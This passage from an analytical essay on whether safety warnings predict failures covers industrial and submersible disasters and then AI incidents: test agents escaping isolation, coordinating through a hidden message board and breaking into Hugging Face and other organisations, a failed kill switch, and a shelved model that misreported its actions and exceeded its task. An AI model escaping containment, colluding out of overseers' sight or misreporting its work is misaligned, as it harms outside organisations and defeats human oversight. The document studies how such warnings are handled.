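|---|---|---|
| Serious lapses in process safety | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| No open and trusting environment | Yes | 2 of 4 |

Serious lapses therefore did not distinguish Texas City, because every site had them. Poor communication was slightly more informative. Someone who knew the panel's findings in advance and picked at random from the three sites with distrust would have had a one-in-three chance of choosing Texas City, compared with one in five if she had picked from all the refineries. But a coin toss for each site would also have put Texas City in the worse group half the time, and five refineries and one explosion are too few to show whether poor communication predicts explosions.

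The panel also carried out its survey after the explosion. Employees at Texas City had just lost colleagues, which may have lowered their opinion of BP, while managers had begun making improvements, which may have raised it. The panel thought the culture at Texas City and Whiting was getting better. A proper test would have involved giving the Telos questionnaire to staff at all five refineries in January 2005 and then counting the fires, leaks and deaths that followed.

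Later events at the five sites offer a rough follow-up to the panel's survey. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) refers to a fatal naphtha release and fire in 2022 at Toledo, one of the three refineries that received a poor verdict. The accident happened about fifteen years after the panel's report, when BP co-owned the site with another company, so it would be a stretch to treat the survey as a forecast of it.

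Investigators can also disagree about what lay behind the same explosion. According to CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007), the panel found no evidence that BP had deliberately skimped on safety to save money, whereas the U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed "drastic cost-cutting". Of the two, only the board was tasked with finding the root causes. It interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and nobody has searched the files at Cherry Point in the same way.

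The panel also criticised BP for treating better injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe, according to Izundu in the *Oil & Gas Journal*. A manager who receives a bleak staff survey and a falling injury rate in the same month may believe the injury rate because it looks objective.

### OceanGate

OceanGate was a small American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in Titan, a submersible with a hull made largely of carbon fibre. David Lochridge was the company's director of marine operations from 2016 to 2018, according to heise online's *Deadly Titanic dive*. In January 2018, he wrote an inspection report that listed faults in the vessel and recommended that nobody dive in it until the company had corrected them. The U.S. Coast Guard's public exhibit file, *Titan Submersible*, includes a quality inspection report and a March 2018 letter to OceanGate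 from the Marine Technology Society, an outside professional body.

Stockton Rush, the chief executive, met Lochridge on 19 January. Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* quotes the transcript, in which Rush said that "there has to be some confidence in senior management" and that checking such things was not everybody's job. OceanGate dismissed Lochridge. He complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles whistleblower retaliation, but eventually dropped the complaint after the company sued him. On 18 June 2023, the Titan imploded on its way to the wreck, killing all five people on board, including Rush.

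The Coast Guard's report, published in August 2025, found that OceanGate used dismissals and the threat of them to discourage staff and contractors from speaking up. Rush had ignored repeated warnings and threatened people who raised concerns, according to Deliso (2025), in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*. The case differs from both readings of Challenger. Lochridge's warning was not diluted on its way to the top, because he addressed it to Rush, and he had not gradually come to accept the danger. Rush responded to the warning by dismissing him.

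Such behaviour ought to be easier for an outsider to detect than a gradual change in what engineers consider normal. A dismissal shortly after a safety report leaves a legal record, and Lochridge took his case to a federal agency five years before anyone died. The weakness was in how the authorities handled his complaint. The Scuba News' *OceanGate's Failures Led to Titan Tragedy, Says U.S. Coast Guard Report* (2025) lists a proposed agreement between the Coast Guard and OSHA to improve how they protect whistleblowers and investigate their claims. A complaint about retaliation may go to an agency with no expertise in submarine hulls and never be examined by the agency that has it.

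Lochridge later testified that it was "inevitable" that something would happen (Michigan Public, 2025). Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report* quotes a similar finding by the Coast Guard, that Rush's leadership made the implosion "almost a certainty". Both judgements were made after the event, when hindsight bias is strongest. Other founders have also overridden their engineers, and presumably the Coast Guard never investigated most of them.

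Lochridge warned about a different hull from the one that imploded, which also complicates the naming claim. OceanGate found a crack in the first hull in 2019 and built a second, also from carbon fibre. The crack is better evidence for Lochridge's judgement than the implosion is, because it appeared in the hull he had warned about. In July 2022, people on board heard a loud bang as the Titan surfaced from the second hull's dive 80. The hull's sensors gave different readings on later dives, but the company kept diving. The sensor data could become a warning only if somebody spoke up about them, and by then the people most likely to do so had left or had good reason to keep quiet.

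### How long a warning has to come true

These warnings preceded their failures by anything from hours to years.

| Warning | Time to the failure | Safe flights or dives in between |
|---|---|---|
| Miller's first memo, January 1978 | 8 years | 24 |
| Boisjoly's memo, July 1985 | 6 months | 5 |
| Call on the eve of the launch, January 1986 | About 12 hours | 0 |
| Texas City survey, January 2005 | 2 months | Not applicable |
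| Lochridge's report, January 2018 | 5 years and 5 months | About 87 |

Testing whether warnings predict failures requires a limit on how long to wait for the failure. With a two-year limit, Miller's and Lochridge's warnings would both count as false alarms. With an eight-year limit, all five warnings would count as correct, but so would many poor ones. If 5% of organisations fail each year, about a third of those warned would fail within eight years even if warnings had no predictive value.

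The number of safe dives also helps to explain why reasonable people stopped listening. Each one gave Rush a little more evidence for his view, and he could have said truthfully that Lochridge's prediction had been wrong 87 times. But a hull that weakens with each dive will also have a record of safe dives until it fails. Past success is good evidence only if the danger stays the same from one dive to the next, which was the point in dispute.

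The more specific warnings came closer to the accident. The night before the launch, the engineers named a part, a temperature and a date, so events could have proved them wrong within a day. Miller named only a part, and the Texas City survey described only a general mood. This suggests that an inspector with little time should start with warnings that include a condition and a deadline, but the evidence is weak because it comes from five cases chosen because they ended in disaster.

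### Voices in the cockpit

Cockpit recordings provide many more cases, and they capture warnings and responses as they happen, so the evidence doesn't depend on memory. Noort and colleagues studied transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018 and found that crews had voiced a concern in 170 of them. They also coded how colleagues responded over the next three turns of conversation, including whether they rejected or ignored the concern. One example in the paper is United Airlines flight 173, which crashed after running out of fuel when concerns about fuel had gone unheeded.

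The paper's abstract does not give the overall share of concerns that colleagues acted on. That figure would be easy to misread because the sample leaves out flights that landed safely, so the share would be lower, possibly far lower, than for all flights in which somebody spoke up.

The study offers some hope that organisations can change how people respond to warnings. From the early 1980s, airlines trained crews in teamwork, partly so that junior staff would speak up and captains would listen. Both behaviours changed over the decades, but only in countries whose cultures are less accepting of unequal power. The researchers took this as a sign that the training was partly effective, although other things in aviation also changed over that period.

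A later study, *Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025), comes closer to the missing comparison by analysing 45 transcripts from crashes and near misses. It reached much the same conclusion about the value of listening as Pandolfo's thesis. With so few cases, the analysis was mainly qualitative, and even a near miss has to be serious enough for somebody to investigate it and publish the transcript. Ordinary flights are harder to study because cockpit voice recorders record over their older audio. Most recordings of flights in which a first officer raised a worry, the captain dealt with it and the aircraft landed without incident have therefore been erased.

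## Warnings inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They also got into part of OpenAI's own research network.

Investigators reconstructed the Challenger and Titan warnings from memos and testimony. In the OpenAI case, computers logged most of the events, so the order of the early signals is fairly certain. It is less clear how people interpreted them, because most of the published evidence on that comes from OpenAI itself. The company's main summary is *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August alongside a longer technical report.

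### Two months of signals

The models were working as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. In many of the training runs and tests, OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. The table shows when the agents broke those limits and who noticed. The 27 June entry is based on the description of the technical report in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The dates when tests restarted and when Hugging Face shut the agents out come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

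| Date | Event | Who noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note for other agents in a shared software store | Apparently nobody | None |
| Late May | An agent used the store as a message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team | None that OpenAI describes |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity | On-call staff | They traced it to a test and advised that the test could continue |
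| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents knocked out the software store | The security team | It opened a security incident, rebuilt the store and let tests restart on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | It shut the agents out on 13 July |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI's security staff | They began stopping the tests and traced the activity to the breach the next day |

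The first trace may be slightly older than 12 May. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary on the LessWrong forum about the technical report, dates an accidental note by another agent to 8 May. Nobody seems to have seen these notes at the time, and they would have been hard to spot among the ordinary files in the store.

People first knew of the problem in late May, when one team at OpenAI saw the message board. In its summary, OpenAI does not name the team, describe anything it reported or explain why the training continued. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* makes the broader claim that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the open internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the security incident in July did not know about the message board or realise how much the agents were communicating.

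On 27 June, the on-call staff linked the suspicious activity to a test in which agents were using the message board and moving through the network, according to the technical report quoted in the LessWrong commentary. They advised that stopping the test "was not required". Agents had gained administrator access to the software store the day before, but the published accounts do not show that the staff knew this.

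The outage on 4 July got a bigger response because it stopped something people needed. The security team blocked the route by which agents had gained extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the message board. Wijk and colleagues report that the first new tests started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By 17:00 the next day, some agents were leaving messages for each other again. The security team had fixed the faults it knew about, but the decision to restart did not account for the habit the agents had shown since May.

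OpenAI did not recognise its part in the breach for another week. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Drawing on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

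### The employees' emails

The New York Times reported on 29 September that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing (article by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, reprinted in the Indian newspaper DT Next). The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

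The reporters saw the messages but quoted none of their wording, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. Two employees also said staff had spent months raising concerns about testing, and messages the newspaper saw included questions about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. The employees said managers dismissed each question or acted too slowly.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company was committed to safety, took any security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He added that OpenAI continued to improve its security practices but recognised "a need to move faster". In the article's account, he neither confirmed nor disputed the email exchange.

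The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), another reprint, uses the word "ignored" in its headline and opening. By the employees' own account, though, executives read the concern, decided that the schedule mattered more, and gave that as their reason, which is not quite ignoring it. For anyone measuring how organisations handle warnings, this is a different fault from leaving an email unanswered. Requiring managers to record the risks they accept might have helped, whereas requiring them to reply to every concern would have made no difference.

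It is unclear when the employees sent the emails. The Times puts them "months before" the models went rogue. Neither reprint is more precise, and nor is *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), which reproduces a summary by one of the reporters. If "months" means at least two, the employees wrote by mid-May, about the time of the first notes on the message board. They would then have been forecasting trouble from a gap in the safeguards, before any team is known to have seen the agents misbehave. If they wrote in June, they could have been reacting to what colleagues had already seen. The emails would be a better example of a predictive warning in the first case, and of staff reporting a known fault in the second.

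Employees had worried about OpenAI's security for much longer, but mostly about theft. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report, cites five people who said that even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, staff raised concerns with leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily steal the company's technology. Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the closed environments in which it tests models. This weakness is much closer to the cause of the breach, but the article doesn't make clear whether anyone complained about it beforehand. OpenAI says it now reviews these tools regularly.

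### Machine alerts and human concerns

| | Alerts and sightings | Employees' emails |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | The behaviour, the software and, by 27 June, the test | A missing safeguard: monitoring during tests |
| Recipient | An internal team, then on-call staff | Top executives |
| Response | Staff investigated the June alert and let the test continue | Executives replied that the tests could not wait |
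| Date | Known to the day or the week | "Months before" |

Only the emails, which also count as risk memos, were clearly warnings. The people who read the 27 June alert did not treat it as a sign of danger. The team that saw the message board in late May may have warned someone, but no published account shows that it did.

The on-call staff had a concrete example of agents escaping their limits but apparently did not take it to anyone senior. As far as anyone has shown, the executives had only a general complaint about monitoring, with no example. An executive who had seen both the emails and the June alert would have had much stronger grounds to delay the tests. The Times does not name the executives who answered, so one of them may have known more than OpenAI's account suggests.

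The early signals also differ from the emails in that they recorded limits agents had already broken. OpenAI's first safety failure therefore happened in May, and the attack on Hugging Face was a much worse failure of the same kind. In that respect, the late-May sighting resembles the soot that engineers found behind the shuttle's O-rings.

### "With the benefit of hindsight"

OpenAI published two versions of its verdict on the same day. The technical report, as quoted by Axios, Fortune and the LessWrong commentary, states that with the benefit of hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary uses "should" instead, which concedes that somebody made a mistake rather than only that an earlier response was possible. Neither version goes as far as The Next Web's headline, since an earlier response might still have failed to prevent the breach. The response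 of 5 July came six days before the attack on Hugging Face and did not prevent it.

Hindsight bias is a danger when judging these decisions. It would be unfair to blame anybody for missing the note of 12 May, which looks important only because of what followed. The decision of 27 June is harder to defend, because by the time staff advised against stopping the test, they had already established that agents meant to be isolated were communicating and moving through the network.

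OpenAI's staff, however, were watching a hacking test, in which agents are supposed to probe software for weaknesses. Such a test may well set off many network security alerts, and OpenAI's summary doesn't give the number that staff closed in the same weeks. To take invented figures, if staff had investigated 50 similar cases by July and one had come before a serious breach, the predictive value of such a warning would be 2%, and stopping the tests for half a day each time would have delayed them by 25 days in total. The real share of escapes that led to serious harm is probably low. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and the Hugging Face breach remained the worst case it had found, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

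A low predictive value does not settle whether the staff should have stopped the test, because a serious breach can do far more harm than a delay. But it does suggest that the person on call was poorly placed to decide. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises the technical report for including essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether the staff considered stopping the test and decided it would be too disruptive, or thought it was normal for agents to be on a message board.

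OpenAI says weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident. It has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. It now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, the reverse of how Lund described the eve of the Challenger launch.

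It is less clear whether the new rule would have changed the decision of 27 June. OpenAI describes the rule in connection with its chain-of-thought monitors, software that checks the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but the June alert came from a cybersecurity tool. For the rule to apply, someone would also have had to class the alert as severe, and the on-call staff evidently did not think it was.

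OpenAI had been using the same monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the breach. It says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That claim also depends on hindsight, because OpenAI studied this incident to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. A fair trial would use the monitors as they were in early July, or test the current ones on incidents that were not used to improve them. Even a perfect monitor can only alert people, and those who received an alert on 27 June let the test continue.

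### What the independent investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days, took no payment and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. Their report covers the agents' behaviour thoroughly but offers little help in working out who at OpenAI missed what. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in late May. The two sides also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation were.

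The 27 June alert falls within the agreed period, but nearly all the data the reviewers saw came from 7 July or later. They saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the software store, and OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps. In that transcript, from 26 June, an agent discovers a message board. This independently confirms that a board existed the day before the on-call staff looked into the alert, but it does not show what the staff thought of it.

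The investigators also report, in a footnote, that several researchers told them the models involved had tended to create and use unauthorised message boards since at least May. This fits OpenAI's dates, but it doesn't show how widely staff knew about the behaviour in June. The interviews took place after the breach, and a researcher who learned about the May incidents in late July could have said the same. An investigator would need staff messages from June to find out how many knew then.

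### Which claim the case supports

The naming claim does fairly well. Employees complained about poor monitoring during tests, and OpenAI later listed the absence of its monitors from these tests among the factors behind the breach. The match is closer than in the Texas City survey, where workers described a general fear of dying. But the Times article doesn't show that the employees predicted an attack on another company or agents working together. Poor monitoring is also a common complaint at fast-growing companies, so the complaint would match many possible failures. Marcus is right that staff warned OpenAI, if that means they warned about a safeguard and not the breach itself.

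Marcus also compares the case with the Ford Pinto scandal, in which managers were seen as knowingly accepting a danger, an explanation Vaughan rejected for Challenger. The executives' reported answer fits that explanation better than the Challenger evidence did, because they apparently gave the schedule as their reason for not acting. The decision of 27 June looks more like Vaughan's normalisation of deviance. OpenAI could have had both faults in the same months, and they would probably have needed separate remedies, such as tougher rules for executives and better training for on-call staff.

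The case provides almost no evidence on whether more frequent warnings go with more failures, because nobody has published a count of internal warnings at OpenAI, let alone one that allows a comparison with its competitors. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked outside systems, according to DT Next. OpenAI had the largest known number of troubling incidents, but it has also been searching its records for them, which tends to raise the count.

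The case gives most support to the handling claim. Besides the emails, OpenAI had at least three occasions between late May and 5 July when better handling could have brought the facts to somebody senior. But this is only one company, chosen because the breach happened. The LessWrong post *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* calls it "highly fortunate" that the agents hacked Hugging Face, because otherwise nobody outside would have learned of the failures inside OpenAI. On-call staff at other developers may have made the same judgement about a similar alert and been lucky.

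OpenAI's handling of concerns since the breach is also in dispute. The company dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the breach, and that Korbak had been METR's technical contact. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and did not link the dismissals to the breach or to METR. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and he described that communication as his job. The three wrote in a joint letter that the way OpenAI had explained the dismissals was making colleagues "afraid to speak".

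The letter's claim about colleagues could be correct even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, as with the missed promotion in Morrison and Milliken's example. If it is correct, staff who see a similar message board will be less likely to report it.

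## Other warnings at AI companies: heeded, unheeded and unresolved

Employees told OpenAI's executives that monitoring was poor, and a breach followed. Other cases at AI companies belong in different cells of the two-by-two table, so this case alone does not show that such warnings usually come true.

| | Harm or a broken limit followed | No harm or broken limit known |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reportedly raised concerns | The Hugging Face breach; a school shooting in Canada by a ChatGPT user | A Texas teenager's violent chats; a model that OpenAI decided not to release |
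| No published warning | Three break-ins by Anthropic's models | Almost every other test and conversation |

These few cases cannot provide the proportions that a fair test needs, but they show how much a case's place in the table depends on who looked for harm and what they published.

### A violent user and the threshold for telling the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a Canadian teenager who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some thought they pointed to possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Managers decided against it, and OpenAI closed the account. Police say that on 10 February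 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself.

OpenAI said it had not referred the account to the police because it had identified no credible or imminent planning. Its threshold for referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others (The Independent, *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave Canadian ministers the same reason in a letter of 26 February. She added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria.

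O'Leary dated some of the changes to "several months ago", which would put them before the shooting. OpenAI did not answer reporters who asked for the exact date, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. The date matters because a company that loosens its criteria can review the cases it turned down under the old ones. O'Leary mentions no such review. She says the teenager had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the teenager's name became public, so closing the first account had not kept her off ChatGPT.

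The managers also had a reason to keep the threshold for police referrals high. In the summer of 2025, staff from several departments met to work out referral criteria, using about ten cases. The investigations team wanted to notify the police far more often than the 15 to 30 times a year then typical. The legal team, reportedly echoing the chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for more privacy. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a later Wall Street Journal report, adds the company's view that too many referrals can also cause harm, for example by distressing a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced.

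That report also describes a teenager in Texas who had used ChatGPT to role-play a shooting at his own school and had uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. Employees debated whether to report him, and OpenAI's leaders decided not to. As far as the employees know, he has not committed any violence since, and accident inquiries never examine cases like this. His messages seem at least as alarming as the published descriptions of the Canadian teenager's. If nothing had happened in Tumbler Ridge, both decisions would now look like sensible restraint. Mint gives no outcomes for most of the other users whose cases staff discussed.

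The Canadian warning strongly supports the naming claim, since staff identified both the person and the kind of harm. It is weaker evidence that the shooting was preventable. Police already knew of the suspect through mental health contacts, and nobody can say what they would have done with a report from OpenAI. Unlike the warnings about the O-rings or the Titan's hull, this one concerned a customer's intentions rather than a defect in the company's own equipment. The victims' lawyers dispute that distinction and accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack.

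Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, and people who were at the school filed thirty more complaints in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the new allegations. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigators judged the messages a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations under Chris Lehane, overruled them. They make the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning without direct knowledge. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part and denied that public relations played any role. His quoted statement does not address whether the investigators recommended a referral.

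If the plaintiffs are right, trained staff thought the case met the threshold and people with other priorities blocked them, whereas if Kwon is right, the staff who decided were following a rule that was too strict. The difference matters to a regulator because a better rule would not stop executives from overriding it. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that British Columbia has since sued as well. Altman apologised to the town in April in a letter that the premier called necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

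OpenAI now reports far more users to the police. It made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), which notes that the company gave no baseline. That rate is roughly 27 to 53 times the 15 to 30 a year in the Wall Street Journal's account, although the two figures come from different sources and may not count the same thing. It would be more useful to know how many of the 200 referrals led police to a real plan. If one in twenty did, OpenAI would have exposed 10 plans and sent officers to 190 people who had none. People would disagree about whether that is acceptable, but at present nobody outside the company and the police can work out the actual proportion.

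### Three break-ins without a known warning

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs with Irregular, a security firm, and found that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given each model a fictional scenario in which it had to break into another machine on the network and retrieve hidden information. The test environments should have been sealed off from the internet but were not, and the models got into real systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

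*OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because it had told the models they had no internet access. A misconfigured test environment is a good example of what Reason calls a latent condition, since it can go unnoticed for months until something exploits it.

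Neither Chan nor Tom's Hardware mentions an earlier warning from Anthropic's staff, so for now the case belongs in the row for cases without one. A warning may still come to light. The emails from OpenAI's employees became public ten weeks after the company admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, and someone at Anthropic may likewise have asked whether the test environments were sealed. It is also quite possible that nobody thought to ask, in which case even a complete count of warnings would not have identified Anthropic beforehand.

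The review also shows that a company listed in the table without a failure may have had one that went undetected. The earliest break-ins happened in April, and two of the three organisations said they had not detected them. From then until the end of July, a researcher comparing AI developers would have recorded Anthropic as having had no failure. Google has since confirmed that its Gemini models hacked three companies earlier in the year, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell an Australian government agency that its agents had got into a Medicare statistics portal. If another developer has no recorded failures, its tests may be well sealed, or it may not have searched its logs.

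### What one alert is worth

Anthropic's three break-ins amount to about one for every 47,000 runs it reviewed. Lesser misbehaviour is much more common. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, such as models getting round safeguards, escaping test environments or hijacking websites. Tom's Hardware, which relays the report, adds that the total includes failed attempts, that some of the tests deliberately pushed models to misbehave, and that most of the incidents had caused no real-world harm. Developers run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a small rate of misbehaviour produces a great many incidents.

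Suppose there were 20,000 incidents, and 100 of them had affected an outside organisation seriously enough for the company to tell it. (OpenAI has notified just over 100 organisations, though some of those cases were probably trivial.) An incident picked at random would then have a 0.5% chance of being serious. An on-call engineer who learned this from experience would reasonably expect the next alert to be harmless.

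If an analyst needs half an hour to read an incident report, she will spend about 100 hours on average for each serious case she finds. Reading all 20,000 reports would take five or six people a year, which is a small expense for a company of this kind. Halting a test for half a day after each incident would lose 10,000 days of testing, which no developer would accept. A low predictive value is therefore a good reason not to halt testing after every incident, but it does little to justify leaving the reports unread.

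Reviewing the incidents that look worst first is more useful than reading them all in order. If analysts could pick out the 1,000 worst-looking incidents, and these included 80 of the 100 serious ones, the share that were serious would rise from 0.5% to 8%. Reader and Gillespie's work on hospital complaints supports this, since the severity of complaints was informative but their number was not. An attempt that failed inside a deliberately hostile test should rank well below a successful connection to a stranger's server.

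A company can acknowledge an alert promptly and still be slow to stop the problem. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic "kill switch" did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. The response would have counted as a success if the company had measured only the time to acknowledgement.

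### The model that OpenAI held back

Days later, OpenAI acted on bad test results before any harm had occurred. On 28 September, it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model did not always accurately report what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not name the evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*.

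Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI's own researchers found the problem, so the case counts as a warning that managers heeded. This warning was probably easier to heed than most. Nobody has described executives resisting a memo or researchers having to fight for their view in a meeting, and the person who explained the decision in public runs the safety teams. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny, having just paused training on its most capable models. Still, the decision meant giving up a model that wrote better than its predecessor and was less likely to leave a job half finished. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and letting it push through obstacles.

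The researchers' tests may well have been accurate about the model's behaviour, and OpenAI could confirm that by running them again. But, as with other warnings that managers heed, nobody can observe the harm that would have followed if they had ignored this one.

Later models will not settle the question either. OpenAI intends to investigate the cause of the problem and keep refining the underlying model for future versions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. If a successor behaves well, that could be because the repair worked or because the flaw never mattered much.

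OpenAI did release the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, so it offers a partial comparison. Before the release, the UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulations. It completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people install) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports these figures and the institute's cautions that OpenAI's standard safeguards were not in use and that the model may have behaved differently if it realised it was in a simulation. If the public version never carries out an attack, the safeguards could be the reason, and the institute's finding would remain untested.

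A better test would compare many models. Developers run safety evaluations on every major release, and the scores vary. If models that scored worse on staying within their task later caused more incidents per million uses, the evaluations would have shown some predictive value, which would indirectly support the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers would need the scores and incident counts for every release, including those that caused no incidents.

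### What a warning must state

Most public warnings from AI employees are more general than any of these, and it is hard to say what would prove them right or wrong. To score a warning later, a reader needs to know how the harm would come about, who received the warning, when the harm was expected, and what event would count as the warning coming true. The recipient matters because nobody can judge how an organisation handled a warning that never reached anyone with the power to act. The time can be a date or a condition such as "if we release this model".

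The table applies these to five warnings, as press accounts describe them.

| Warning | Mechanism | Recipient | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff on the Canadian user, 2025 | A user carries out violence described in chats | Senior managers | None reported | Gun violence |
| Tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | The model exceeds its task and misreports its actions | The company | On release | None reported |
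| Jan Leike's resignation, 2024 | Products take priority over safety | The public | None | None |
| Daniel Kokotajlo's interview, 2024 | Safety staff leave while advanced AI gets closer | The press | "Fairly close" | OpenAI unready for the consequences |
| Employees' fears, November 2026 | Models cheat and hide their reasoning | Colleagues and a reporter | None | Loss of control |

Only the first two could be scored with much confidence, and neither is complete. The four elements are for judging a set of warnings afterwards, and a manager may have to act on two of them rather than wait for a complete warning. OpenAI's old threshold for telling the police seems to have required something roughly like a complete warning, with a target, a means and a time, and it missed a case that staff had correctly identified.

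Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team working on the control of superhuman AI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This is a claim about safety culture, which later events can make more or less plausible but can hardly refute. The following month, current and former employees of AI companies published the "Right to Warn" open letter, in which they mainly asked for protection when they raise concerns. The letter is relevant to how likely employees are to report concerns, and it is fair to judge it by whether companies created those protections.

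Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI* that about 30 people had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 were left by August 2024. He could not speak to everyone's reasons for leaving, but he suspected that they shared his. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. An outsider could count departures like these at every AI developer and check whether companies that lose more safety staff have more failures later. The count would need to be compared with departures from other teams, because people at fast-growing companies change jobs often.

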